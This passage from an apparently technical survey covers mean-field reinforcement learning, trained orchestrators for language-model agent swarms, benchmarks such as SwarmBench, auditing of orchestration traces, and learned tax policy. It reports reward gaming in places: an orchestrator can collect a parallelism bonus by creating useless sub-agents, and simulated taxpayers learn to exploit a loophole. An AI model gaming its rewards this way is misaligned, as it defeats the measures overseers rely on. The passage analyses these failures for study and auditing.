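Carmona and Laurière prove that a law of this form is the unique optimum under conditions that keep the discounted costs finite. A planner who knows the constants can calculate K and L by solving two separate *Riccati equations*, which are standard in control theory. Otherwise, the planner can learn K and L by gradient descent.

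The cost of the deviations, as a function of K, is proportional to

C(K) = (3 + 4K²) / (1 − 0.8(1 − K)²)

The numerator is the cost of one squared degree of deviation. The denominator comes from summing what remains of that deviation on later steps. C falls from 15 at K = 0 to 5 at K = 1/2.

Gradient descent repeatedly changes K by the slope times a step size, in the direction that lowers the cost. At K = 0 the slope is −120. A step size of 0.002 moves K to 0.24, where the cost is 6.0. A step size of 0.05 moves K to 6, where every correction overshoots, the deviation grows fivefold at each step and the total cost is infinite. Gradient descent therefore needs a starting point with finite cost and sufficiently small steps. It then can't get stuck at a bad solution here, because K = 1/2 is the only finite-cost point where the slope is zero.

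Carmona and Laurière's general analysis uses the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires the squared slope to be at least a fixed multiple of the excess cost above the minimum. If the condition holds and the policy updates are small enough, each update removes at least a constant fraction of the excess. However, a policy with finite cost can still be unstable. At K = −0.1, deviations grow by 10 per cent per time step, but discounting keeps their total cost finite.

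Without a formula for C, the learner has to estimate the slope from simulations. At K = 0.24, it could try K = 0.14 and K = 0.34, where the costs are 7.54 and 5.31. This gives an estimated slope of −11.1, compared with the true slope of −10.0. Trying values closer together would reduce this bias, but random variation in the simulated costs would then distort the estimate more. Carmona and Laurière use the same principle, making small random changes to the parameters and measuring the resulting cost.

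They apply this method with an idealised simulator of the infinite population and with a simulator of N agents. They prove that it converges even when the learner observes only the N agents, and illustrate the extra error with numerical experiments.

For the heat pumps, the effect of a finite population can be calculated exactly. The individual shocks of N rooms don't quite cancel, so a little of the variation between rooms moves into the mean. If individual and common variation are equally large, the total cost rises from 12.5 to 12.5 + 2.5/N, or by 0.2 per cent for 100 rooms. The best values of K and L don't change, because they don't depend on the size of the shocks. In this model, a learner can therefore find the right policy for a large population by simulating a small one. However, the weather affects every room in a run, so the noise it adds to the learner's estimates can be averaged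 out only by simulating more or longer runs, not more rooms.

### When a new policy changes the population

Ordinary policy-gradient methods run the policy for a single agent and then make the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. In a large population, changing the shared policy also changes the population that every agent faces, and these methods don't account for that effect.

The two-road example shows the consequences. Let θ be the probability that a driver takes road A, so the share of drivers on A is also θ. The average travel time is θ² + (1 − θ), and its slope is 2θ − 1. That slope is the sum of two terms:

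- The direct effect is θ − 1, the difference in travel time between road A and road B if traffic stays the same.
- The population effect is θ, the delay that additional traffic on road A causes for the drivers already there.

At the planner's solution, θ = 1/2, the two terms cancel. An algorithm that uses only the direct effect computes a slope of −1/2 there and keeps sending more drivers to road A. It stops only when everyone takes A, so designers who asked for the best common outcome get the game's equilibrium instead. An auditor who read only the objective in the training code would find nothing wrong, because the error is in the gradient.

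Meunier, Pham and Reisinger (2026), in *Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control*, derive the complete gradient for problems with finitely many states and time steps and no common noise. It adds two terms to the usual single-agent term: one for the population distribution's effect on rewards, and one for its effect on the agents' transitions and the policy's action probabilities. Recorded trajectories are not enough to estimate these two terms, because they don't show what would have happened to an agent with the same policy in a slightly different population.

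Meunier and colleagues therefore have the simulated agent respond to a slightly altered distribution. If θ = 1/2 and the log-odds of road A (the logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's) rise by 0.1, the share on A rises to about 0.525. The half of drivers who use A now take 0.025 longer, so the average trip lengthens by 0.0125, or 0.125 per unit of log-odds. At θ = 1/2 the log-odds change four times as fast as θ, so the population effect is 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, matching the direct calculation.

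Their algorithm, MF-REINFORCE, makes random changes of this kind to the distribution at every time step. It also estimates how the distribution responds to the policy, which is the factor of four in the example. The paper proves that the gradient estimate approaches the true gradient as the changes shrink, and bounds the estimate's bias and mean squared error. The approach requires a simulator in which the experimenter can choose the distribution an agent responds to, which is rarely possible with a real population.

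Some methods include the population effect automatically. Q-learning on a grid does so because the simulator returns the next distribution. Testing different values of K and L also does, provided the whole population uses the new values in each simulation.

### Neural actor-critic methods

An *actor-critic* method trains two functions, usually neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the long-run cost or reward, which gives the actor a less noisy training signal than the outcome of a single run.

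Carmona and Laurière adapt a well-known method of this kind, deep deterministic policy gradient, to population distributions. In the cybersecurity network, the actor takes only the four shares of computers as input and outputs four probabilities of requesting a change, so it doesn't need a table with 344 million entries. Carmona and Laurière conclude from experiments on this network and on a distribution-planning problem that the method works in practice. They note that convergence guarantees for neural networks in this setting are still being researched. The experiments mainly simulate the infinite population directly, so they are evidence about the learning method, not about how well its policies work for a network of, say, 200 computers.

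Other 2026 methods follow a representative agent and its population together in continuous time. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Mean-Field Control*, Bayraktar, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) train a critic whose estimate depends on one agent's state and the distribution of all the others. Their gradient has a representative term and a population term, like the two effects on the road. Both terms come directly from the critic, whereas the closest earlier method had to solve an additional equation. However, the new method assumes that the dynamics are known. The experiments cover a linear-quadratic model of financial systemic risk, which has an exact solution for comparison, and the movement of a crowd avoiding congestion.

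*Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that the dynamics are known. It also lets agents affect one another through both their actions and their states. In one experiment, traders sell their holdings, and heavy selling by the population lowers the price for all of them.

If every trader in such a market randomises its orders, the distribution of orders changes, and so does the market the algorithm is learning about. Cheng and colleagues therefore optimise deterministic policies, and add noise to the actions or the network's parameters only for exploration. They report that the method is efficient and stable in the trading problem and in a second problem, where moving agents have to reach a common velocity.

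A deterministic policy doesn't suit every population, because it can't assign different actions to agents in the same state, such as the cold rooms in the first section. But the traders' states vary continuously, so two traders are rarely in exactly the same state and the policy can give them different orders.

### Training together and acting locally

The simplest approach in ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning is to let each agent learn independently and treat the others as part of its environment. That environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too, so the usual convergence guarantees don't apply.

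*Centralised training with decentralised execution* addresses this problem. The algorithm uses information about the whole system during training, but each agent acts on its own observations in operation. The traffic-signal controller in the first section is an example. The agents may all share one policy, which leaves fewer parameters to learn. But Carmona and Laurière point out that centralised training doesn't always scale to large populations, because it can still depend on the joint actions of all N agents. Mean-field learning avoids this dependence, but only for exchangeable agents.

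The two approaches may also need different information when they run. The optimal law for the heat pumps uses the average temperature m, so someone has to measure and broadcast it. If each heat pump instead measures only its own room's current temperature and follows a linear rule, a = −kx, the single number k must replace both K and L. When individual and common variation are equally large, the best k is about 0.32 and the total cost is 13.1, compared with 12.5 when every heat pump receives the average. The broadcast therefore lowers the cost by about 5 per cent, which the designers can weigh against the price of a communication network and the risk that it fails.

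Without common shocks, a clock can replace the broadcast, just as a timetable could for the servers. Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Rapid Mean-Field Formation Transport with a Shared-Representation Neural Fokker–Planck Controller*, train a shared policy of this kind to move a swarm of robots into a formation. One neural network has two outputs, the predicted density of robots and the control signal. Training penalises four things:

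- a predicted density that is inconsistent with the known dynamics;
- a predicted density that doesn't match the starting distribution;
- simulated robots that are far from the target formation at selected times;
- the effort of moving.

The comparison with the target does not depend on which robot is where, so no robot has an assigned place. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed and each robot computes its movement from its own position and the time.

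In experiments with two-dimensional formations, Zhou and Xu's controller had lower errors than two standard alternatives, one using artificial attracting and repelling forces and one in which agents move towards agreement. Their theorem bounds the error of the predicted density for a space whose edges wrap around, but the experiments use boxes with boundaries. In the model, the robots affect one another only through the common objective, so the results don't show whether the policy would work if robots slowed each other down in a crowd.

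### Learning from a sample of agents

Measuring the whole population may be impractical. Suppose the room temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the operator measures 25 randomly chosen rooms. The estimate of m then has a standard error of 2/√25 = 0.4 degrees. The optimal law is a = −0.5x + 0.25m, so an error of 0.4 degrees in m changes the action by 0.1 degrees.

The effect of sampling error also depends on whether the heat pumps share a sample. If the operator broadcasts a single estimate, every heat pump makes the same error, and the errors don't cancel however many rooms there are. If each heat pump takes its own independent sample, the errors nearly cancel in a large population, but each heat pump needs 25 readings.

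Learning a policy from samples is harder than applying a known one. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* studies a learner that has a log of past episodes but no simulator. Each episode contains one agent's trajectory and the states and actions of K sampled agents at every time step.

The paper's test problem is a delivery network with five origins, five destinations and two layers of four intermediate nodes each. Each of the 25 origin-destination pairs has 16 routes, which makes 400 combinations. A small sample gives a poor estimate of the share of deliveries in most of them. But travel times depend only on the loads on 56 links, and every delivery that uses a link provides information about its load. The learner isn't given the links that each route uses, so it has to learn a useful summary of the population from the data.

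All the neural networks in the experiments had the same number of parameters and the same training budget. The network that learned a summary predicted rewards better, and led to policies closer to equilibrium, than networks that did not fully exploit this structure. With enough data, it performed nearly as well as a network given the true distribution. These results are for a single-step game in which agents pursue their own rewards. The paper suggests that a similar approach could serve a common objective, but its guarantee covers only equilibria.

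A log also covers only the populations that earlier policies produced. A new policy may create traffic that nobody has recorded, and a driver who deviates from it may take a route with no data. The algorithm therefore calculates optimistic and pessimistic estimates of each policy's value. It chooses the policy for which even the optimistic estimate of a driver's gain from deviating is small. The guarantee includes an additional error because the learner observes only K agents at a time.

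Knowing the current loads exactly may not be enough to evaluate an action. The paper proves that two policies can produce the same loads now but different loads later, so the same action in the same state has a different long-run value under each policy. A learner that evaluates actions therefore has to predict the whole future path of the population.

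## Trained orchestrators for language-model agents

The policies in the previous section respond to numbers, such as a room's temperature or the share of agents on a server. An orchestrator of language-model agents has to respond to what the agents write. Developers also train it by reinforcement learning, but so far with at most tens or hundreds of agents.

### Orchestration as a decision process

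Suppose a user asks for the opening year and annual passenger numbers of 40 metro systems. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, treat such work as a sequence of decisions by one orchestrator. The state is the task together with a record of the calls so far: which worker ran, which earlier outputs it read and what it returned. The action is either to call a worker and choose which earlier outputs it may read, or to stop. When the orchestrator stops, the result receives a score R between 0 and 1. The orchestrator maximises the expected value of

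R − λ × (total cost of the calls)

where λ sets the price of computation. The workers' own policies stay fixed, so this is a standard reinforcement-learning problem with a single decision maker.

The orchestrator can pass on or withhold each earlier output, so the number of possible actions grows quickly. With M workers and k earlier outputs, there are M × 2^k + 1 actions. Eight workers and 4 outputs give 129 actions, and the same workers with 20 outputs give more than 8 million. The state also has no fixed size, because every call adds text to it.

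Zhang extends the model to systems that create agents during the task. Creating an agent changes who can act later, so the value of a situation depends on the whole history of events. Zhang offers this as a vocabulary for comparing systems and proves no theorems about it.

### The five decisions, and whether anyone trains the last

The five decisions in Zhang's survey look like this for the metro table:

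- *When to create a sub-agent.* The orchestrator can look up all 40 cities itself or divide them among helpers.
- *Whom to delegate to.* Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, have the orchestrator choose each sub-agent's role, underlying language model, tools and instructions.
- *How to communicate.* A sub-agent may receive the whole request or only its own cities, and may return all its notes or only the figures.
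- *How to combine the results.* One sub-agent may have counted journeys and another boardings, which makes a journey with one change count twice.
- *When to stop.* Another round of checking costs time and may find nothing.

Zhang found no method that explicitly trained the stopping decision. The search ended on 4 May 2026 and covered 84 selected works, so it could have missed some.

The finding no longer holds if a trained "stop" action is enough. Liu and Xiong's method includes stopping among the actions it trains, and a penalty on computation encourages its use. In their main setting, the penalty λ is 0.076 for every 32,768 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). A call that uses 3,277 tokens therefore incurs a penalty of 0.0076, so it is worthwhile only if it raises expected accuracy by at least 0.76 percentage points. In their other setting, where λ = 1, the call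 must raise it by at least 10 points.

This is still weak evidence about learning when to stop. The orchestrator makes at most five decisions, or four on programming tasks, so the limit ends many runs that a bad stopping rule might have prolonged. None of the reported comparisons isolates the stopping choice.

### How Moonshot trained Agent Swarm

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a trained orchestrator at a larger scale. K2.5 is a language model with about a trillion parameters. In Agent Swarm mode, it splits up a task, creates sub-agents and runs them in parallel. Moonshot's Kimi website lists limits of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps.

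Training updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the algorithm treats their answers as observations, like the results of a web search. Moonshot says it freezes them because training everything together tends to be unstable, and because the final score is a poor measure of each sub-agent's work. A sub-agent may make a mistake even when the final answer is correct, or most of the work may be good when the answer is wrong. To save computation, training starts with small sub-agents and moves on to larger ones.

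The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. An orchestrator trained on r_perf alone may never learn to delegate, because it delegates badly at first and scores better by doing everything itself. Moonshot calls this *serial collapse*. The term r_parallel counters it by rewarding the creation of sub-agents.

An orchestrator can collect that bonus by creating dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The term r_finish discourages this by rewarding the share of subtasks that sub-agents complete, but it can't prevent it entirely, since a pointless subtask may be easy to complete. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so only the final result counts by the end of training. Zhang notes that Moonshot hasn't published the schedule for this reduction or enough other detail for anyone to reproduce the training.

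Moonshot also limits how long each run may take, measured in *critical steps*. For each stage of the work, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose each metro system takes 5 steps to look up. The totals below leave out the final step of combining the results.

| Plan for the 40 cities | Critical steps | Total steps |
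|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 200 | 200 |
| Ten sub-agents with 4 cities each | 1 + 20 = 21 | 201 |
| One sub-agent with 22 cities, nine with 2 each | 1 + 110 = 111 | 201 |
| Two sub-agents for each group of 4 cities, duplicating the work | 1 + 20 = 21 | 401 |

The measure rewards dividing the work evenly. It doesn't penalise the duplication in the last row, which doubles the total computation without lengthening the critical path.

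The training tasks also encourage parallel work. They include searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel. Moonshot reports that accuracy and the number of agents running in parallel both rose during training.

### What the swarm gained

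Moonshot compares the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests:

| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, questions that need extensive web research | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, large tables to fill in from the web | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp may come from how it handles limited memory. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long search can reach that limit. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history as it neared the limit, its score rose from 60.6 to 74.9, and the swarm's lead shrank from 17.8 points to 3.5. The swarm avoids the problem because each sub-agent keeps its own notes and returns only the relevant results. On WideSearch the single agent could not discard its history, and according to the Kimi website, tasks that exceeded the limit counted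 as failures.

The speedup is easier to attribute to parallel work. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a target accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and its advantage grew as the target rose from 30 to 70 per cent. Moonshot also reports that running time fell by 80 per cent in internal tests.

These are a company's own results. They compare a swarm with a single agent, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from training the orchestrator and how much from having sub-agents at all. Separating the two would require comparing trained and untrained orchestrators with the same sub-agents.

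### Dividing credit among agents

Moonshot freezes the sub-agents, so it doesn't have to divide credit among them, but the orchestrator's decisions still share one score. The algorithm makes several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and everything the orchestrator wrote in a successful attempt gets a credit of +0.5, including a wasteful decision to look up Paris twice. Such errors should average out over many problems, but Zhang argues that the signal for any one decision gets harder to detect as runs get longer.

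Designers who want to train the workers as well need to know what each one contributed. A simple measure is the *difference reward*, the team's score minus the score it would have had without that agent. It can mislead when agents duplicate or depend on one another:

- Two checkers both catch the same fatal error. Removing either changes nothing, so both get 0, although the team would fail without them.
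- A search agent finds a document and an analyst interprets it. The team scores 1 with both and 0 if either is missing, so each gets 1 and the credits add up to twice the score.

The *Shapley value* handles both cases. It is the amount an agent raises the score when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. Each agent in the two examples gets 1/2. An exact calculation is difficult because it needs the score of every possible sub-team, and each score would require running the task again. For 100 sub-agents there are about 10^30 sub-teams. Zhang also notes that nobody has worked out how to apply the Shapley value when the set of agents changes during a run.

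Training can also assign credit to units smaller than an agent, such as a single message. A critic's warning that a plan can't work may decide the outcome of a run with hundreds of routine steps. In Zhang's pool, 23 works attach a training signal to individual agents, while two attach one to messages. Only one of those two works estimates what would have happened without the message.

The decision to create an agent is especially hard to evaluate from past runs. If an orchestrator creates a fact-checker only for difficult tables, runs with a fact-checker will fail more often than runs without one, even if the fact-checker helps every time. A fair comparison needs runs that reach the same point and then differ only in whether the orchestrator creates the agent. Zhang observes that ordinary training may produce no such runs, because the orchestrator takes one branch and never generates the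 other. Making the orchestrator occasionally choose at random would produce them, but some of those choices would be bad.

The mean-field methods in the previous section avoided this problem because all agents ran the same policy. The learner had to estimate only the effect of changing that policy for all agents at once, and did not have to rank them.

### Decisions that pay off only together

Even perfect credit for each decision can miss improvements that require changing two decisions at once. Suppose an orchestrator chooses format A or B for each of two workers, whose outputs fit together only if the formats match. Its inputs for the second choice don't show the first, so it chooses at random both times and succeeds half the time. If one choice shifts towards A while the other stays 50/50, the success rate is still one half. Neither decision earns any credit, so an ordinary algorithm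 finds no improvement.

Now let both choices lean towards A, with probability (1 + η)/2. The formats match with probability

((1 + η)/2)² + ((1 − η)/2)² = (1 + η²)/2

which reaches 1 at η = 1. The whole gain, η²/2, comes from the interaction between the two decisions.

Liu and Xiong prove that the difference between any two orchestration policies, an old one and a new one, is exactly the sum of the effects of single decisions, pairs of decisions, triples and so on, provided the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one might take. Their algorithm, IAPO, estimates the effects of single decisions and pairs, and puts a limit on the rest. It keeps a running total, so it can include every pair of decisions in one pass over a run.

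IAPO then tests each proposed update on new runs and adopts it only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement is positive. The bound's error probability was 5 per cent in the experiments with language models. The guarantee covers the average of score minus cost on tasks like those in the test, so an update that lowers accuracy can pass if it saves enough tokens. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a rare, serious failure.

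The limit on the omitted terms also gets looser as runs get longer. To keep the same limit, an orchestrator that makes 100 decisions can change its policy only one twentieth as much per update as one that makes five. Moonshot allows 100 orchestrator steps in its WideSearch test, so this could matter in practice.

Liu and Xiong hid problems from five standard tests of mathematics, reading and programming among 30 to 90 pieces of other problems. The orchestrator could call eight roles, including a planner, an evidence finder and a checker, all played by the same small language model. Removing the interaction term lowered accuracy by 17.3 points on one programming test and 7.2 on the other, but changed it by 1.4 points or less on the remaining three tests.

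The plans suggest why. A tool that tests and repairs programs is useful only if an earlier decision has produced a program. IAPO used this tool in all four programming runs, and the version without interactions never proposed it. Likewise, calling the analyst alone lowered accuracy on every test, but calling it after the evidence finder raised accuracy.

Liu and Xiong also report higher accuracy than fifteen published systems on all five tests with a comparable number of tokens, though the lead was negligible on two of them. That comparison is less informative than the one without the interaction term, because IAPO's evidence finder has a search tool that the other systems lack. One training run on the programming test MBPP used about 170 million tokens. A single IAPO attempt on that test used 5,100 tokens, compared with 121,900 for the strongest competitor, so the tokens saved would match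 those used in training after about 1,500 problems.

### SwarmBench

Gao and colleagues compare ten language models as orchestrators on 400 problems in eight tasks. Three tasks mainly test how well the orchestrator splits up work: competition mathematics, downloading batches of files and answering questions about many long documents. Three test delegation: reviewing papers from several perspectives, finding the cause of a computer failure, and a treasure hunt that needs two kinds of agent. The other two, writing long surveys and filling in tables from the web, test how well the orchestrator combines results.

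Every orchestrator draws on the same pool of language models for its sub-agents. It may not use tools or answer the question itself, and part of the task is hidden from it, so that its score depends on how well it manages the others. The table gives results for some of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Mathematics | Downloads | Failure causes | Web tables | Average of all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
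| GPT-5.4, orchestrating | 83.0 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, orchestrating | 60.0 | 61.5 | 5.5 | 31.7 | 43.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, orchestrating | 44.0 | 34.3 | 2.0 | 19.1 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5, orchestrating | 57.1 | 36.5 | 8.8 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone | 31.6 | 40.1 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 23.8 |

GPT-5.4 came first on six of the eight tasks, but even it found the cause of only one in ten computer failures. Newer models have since replaced several of the ten models tested, so the pattern of scores is more useful than the ranking.

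The single-agent scores come from the models in the sub-agent pool, which are mostly weaker than the orchestrators, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.4 would have done better alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model tested in both roles, scored 9.3 points higher on average as an orchestrator than alone. It did better as an orchestrator on six tasks, but worse on downloads and failure causes. With about 50 problems per task, a gap of one or two points is roughly one problem.

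Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth of the ten, even though it was trained to orchestrate. It ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. One possible explanation is that K2.5 learned to orchestrate copies of itself with Moonshot's tools, whereas SwarmBench gave it other sub-agents and removed those tools. Zhang similarly argues that a model trained in one *harness*, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and permitted actions, may behave as a different policy in another. Auditors therefore have to test an orchestrator in the harness in which it will run.

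Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade the orchestrators' conduct. The orchestrators received lower grades for combining results than for splitting up or delegating work, and weaker models had particular trouble with combining results. Moonshot's two auxiliary rewards don't address this weakness directly, because they are given for creating sub-agents and finishing subtasks. Only the score for the final result depends on how well the orchestrator combines the sub-agents' work.

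Gao and colleagues propose SwarmExp as an alternative to retraining. It extracts lessons from past runs and adds them to the orchestrator's prompt. They report consistent improvements on several tasks. An auditor can read the lessons because they are ordinary text, but reading them doesn't show how the orchestrator will use them.

### Central, independent and peer coordination

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, described in the first section, errors tended to spread further in teams without central verification.

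Liu and Xiong's data also allow a comparison between independent agents and agents that talk to one another without an orchestrator. One of their fifteen published systems takes five separate answers and accepts the majority, and another has agents debate. Both used the same model and a similar number of tokens, 42,500 and 44,600 per problem on average. Debate was more accurate on four of the five tests and less accurate on MBPP. Over the four tests included in the paper's overall score, debate averaged 63.2 per cent and voting 59.8.

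A single plain answer also averaged 59.8 per cent, using only 6,500 tokens. Of the twelve multi-agent and automatically designed systems in the comparison, only three did better, and two scored below 20 per cent. These results show that adding agents can make a system much worse, but they come from one small model on unusually long inputs and may not carry over to stronger models.

Peer coordination can help when agents explore a large space of possible solutions. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), swarms of 5, 18 and 48 agents searched for materials-physics models with certain properties and could build on one another's findings. They outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools. But each comparison used only two isolated agents, so the swarms also had more attempts in total.

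Larger swarms weren't reliably better. On one physics model, the best score rose from 7.06 with 5 agents to 10.76 with 48, although one of the two runs with 18 agents reached only 4.39. On the other model, the best score was about 16 at every size. The experiment had no central orchestrator, so it can't show whether one would have used the same agents better.

### How many agents the evidence covers

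Kimi K2.5's team of 100 sub-agents is the largest in Zhang's survey with a published account of how the orchestrator was trained. The later K2.6 has the 300 sub-agents mentioned in the first section and can take up to 4,000 steps, but there is no comparable account of its training. Most academic systems in the survey have small or moderate teams and run for 10 to 100 steps, and Liu and Xiong's orchestrator makes at most five decisions. Zhang also describes a project in which 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude built a C compiler over roughly 2,000 sessions, but nothing published shows that anyone trained them to coordinate. The coordinators that emerged among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 don't add to this evidence, because nobody had planned them.

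Mean-field control assumes thousands of agents or more. For 10,000 exchangeable agents, the 1/√N error is of order 0.01. If an orchestrator divides 300 sub-agents evenly among 20 roles, each role has 15, and 1/√15 is about 0.26. Sub-agents in the same role also have different instructions and notes, so they may not be exchangeable. Adding more agents would not be enough to make the mean-field guarantees apply, because designers would also need a way to summarise what the agents have written, comparable to the share of agents on a server.

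### What an orchestration trace records

An *orchestration trace* records a run as a graph. In Zhang's version, the nodes are events: the orchestrator's decisions, the creation of sub-agents, messages, tool calls, returned results and the steps that combine them. Each event includes the agent's name, its role and the content. Links show which events depended on others, such as a tool call on the decision that authorised it. Zhang has published a standard file format for traces and a program that checks whether a file follows it.

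Suppose the finished metro table gives the wrong passenger figure for Madrid. With a complete trace, an auditor can answer several questions:

- Which sub-agent first reported the figure, and what source did it use?
- Did the orchestrator send the figure to a checker before putting it in the table?
- Did another sub-agent return a different figure that the orchestrator discarded?
- Which other agents received the wrong figure?
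- Did the sub-agents really work in parallel, or did one hold up the rest?

The auditor needs a separate log for every sub-agent, as well as the version of each model and its harness. The orchestrator's transcript isn't enough, because sub-agents in Moonshot's design return only selected results. The orchestrator may receive "Madrid" and a number, for example, but not the web page they came from.

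A link in the trace shows that an agent received a message, but not whether the message affected its answer. An auditor can test this by restarting the run from that point without the message. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one new run could differ by chance, and a fair comparison needs several runs with the message and several without it. A learning algorithm needs the same experiment to assign credit.

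A trace also can't show why the orchestrator learned to act as it did. If the orchestrator creates ten sub-agents for a simple question, the cause could be a leftover habit from the bonus for parallel work or a sensible response to earlier failures. To tell these apart, an auditor would need the reward schedule and saved versions of the orchestrator from different stages of training.

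## Steering agents through incentives and information

An orchestrator can tell its sub-agents what to do, but a tax authority or a recommendation service can only change what people gain or what they know, and it has to predict how they will respond. A planner that moves agents between servers needs a model of the system, and one that works through incentives or information also needs a model of what the agents want and how they learn.

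### Two levels of learning

In the two-road example from the first section, road A takes time m, where m is the share of drivers on it, and road B always takes time 1. If the road authority charges a toll τ on road A, in units of travel time, and returns the money to all drivers in equal shares, drivers switch until the two roads are equally attractive. This happens when m + τ = 1, so m = 1 − τ. The average trip then takes (1 − τ)² + τ, which is lowest at τ = 1/2. At that toll, half the drivers take each road and the average trip takes 0.75, the lowest average a planner with full authority could achieve.

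The general problem has the same two levels:

choose the rule θ that maximises W(θ, π*(θ))

Here W is the planner's objective, and π*(θ) is how the agents behave when each does the best it can for itself under θ. The agents solve the inner problem, and the planner solves the outer one.

The planner can't judge a rule until the agents have adapted to it. On the first day of the toll everyone is still on road A, and the average trip lasts 1 whatever the toll is. If the planner and the agents learn at the same time, each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. Suppose the share of drivers on A moves halfway to its new equilibrium each week, while the authority raises the toll by twice the amount by which that share exceeds one half. Starting with no toll and everyone on A, the share falls to one half after two weeks, but by then the toll is 2, four times the right amount. Road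 A almost empties, the authority cuts the toll to zero, the drivers come back, and the cycle never settles. If the authority adjusts the toll a quarter as fast, the swings die out and the toll settles at 1/2.

### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a tax planner and the taxpayers together by reinforcement learning. In the main experiments, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. The agents differ in building skill, which determines how many coins a house brings in. Each agent's utility is

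u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where C is the number of coins it has and L is the total labour it has done. Because η is positive, an extra coin is worth less to a rich agent than to a poor one.

A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner, a neural network, sets a tax rate for each of several fixed income brackets. All agents face the same rates and receive equal shares of the revenue. With a flat rate of 30 per cent, for example, agents earning 100 and 20 coins would pay 30 and 6, get back 18 each, and end up with 88 and 32. The planner observes agents' trades but not their skills. It maximises either equality times productivity, or an average of utilities that gives more weight to agents with lower incomes.

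Training everyone from scratch could fail because beginners pay for their labour and their taxes but earn very little, so they may stop trying. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties in order:

1. The agents learn to earn a living while the cost of labour rises gradually.
2. Taxes come in gradually. The rates are highly random at first, so the agents learn to respond to many different tax schedules.
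3. The planner begins to optimise the rates. A bonus for randomness keeps both levels exploring and makes them adapt to each other gradually.

This is like teaching drivers the best response to every possible toll before the authority starts choosing tolls. The authority can then see the effect of a new toll almost at once.

The researchers first checked the method on an economy of 100 agents who each make a single decision. In this case, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax rates, based on the distribution of incomes and their *elasticity*, or how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. The learned rates closely matched the formula's.

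In the trading economy, the learned taxes did better than the formula. On the main map with four agents, the weighted average of utilities was over 8 per cent higher and equality times productivity was over 12 per cent higher. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 47 per cent more equality and 11 per cent less productivity than in an economy without taxes.

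The comparison was reasonably fair to Saez's formula, because Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticities and used the one that worked best, about 3. A standard estimate from the simulated tax records gave 0.87. Much of the discrepancy comes from trade, because the formula assumes that one agent's response doesn't affect the others. When the planner raises the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the poorest agents earn less even though their own incomes never reach that bracket.

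The agents also learned to avoid tax. The planner set its highest rates on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins, and lower rates just above and below, so agents could pay less by earning unevenly. A simplified schedule might charge no tax on the first 40 coins, 60 per cent on the next 120 and 10 per cent on anything more. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years would then pay 144 in total, while one that earns 40 and then 280 would pay 84. Zheng and colleagues saw no such behaviour under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income. The learned schedule still scored higher than the US one, even with agents exploiting this loophole.

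Anyone can read the planner's tax rates, but the rates don't show why it chose them. Zheng and colleagues write that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules, and that the results are not ready for real policy use. A later paper, *TaxAgent* (2025), instead uses a language model to set taxes, and reports a better social outcome than Saez's formula and two other tax systems, also in simulation.

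### Pandemic rules that people can read

The same group also tried a planner simple enough to inspect. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The agents are the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each of which chooses one of ten levels of restrictions every day. The planner is the federal government, which can't impose restrictions but can pay every resident up to $55 a day. Each government maximises a weighted sum of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index, based on output. Lost output hurts a state more when its output is already low, so federal payments reduce the harm it suffers from strict restrictions.

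The policies are *log-linear*. State i chooses level j with a probability proportional to

exp(b_ij + sum over k of o_k × W_kj)

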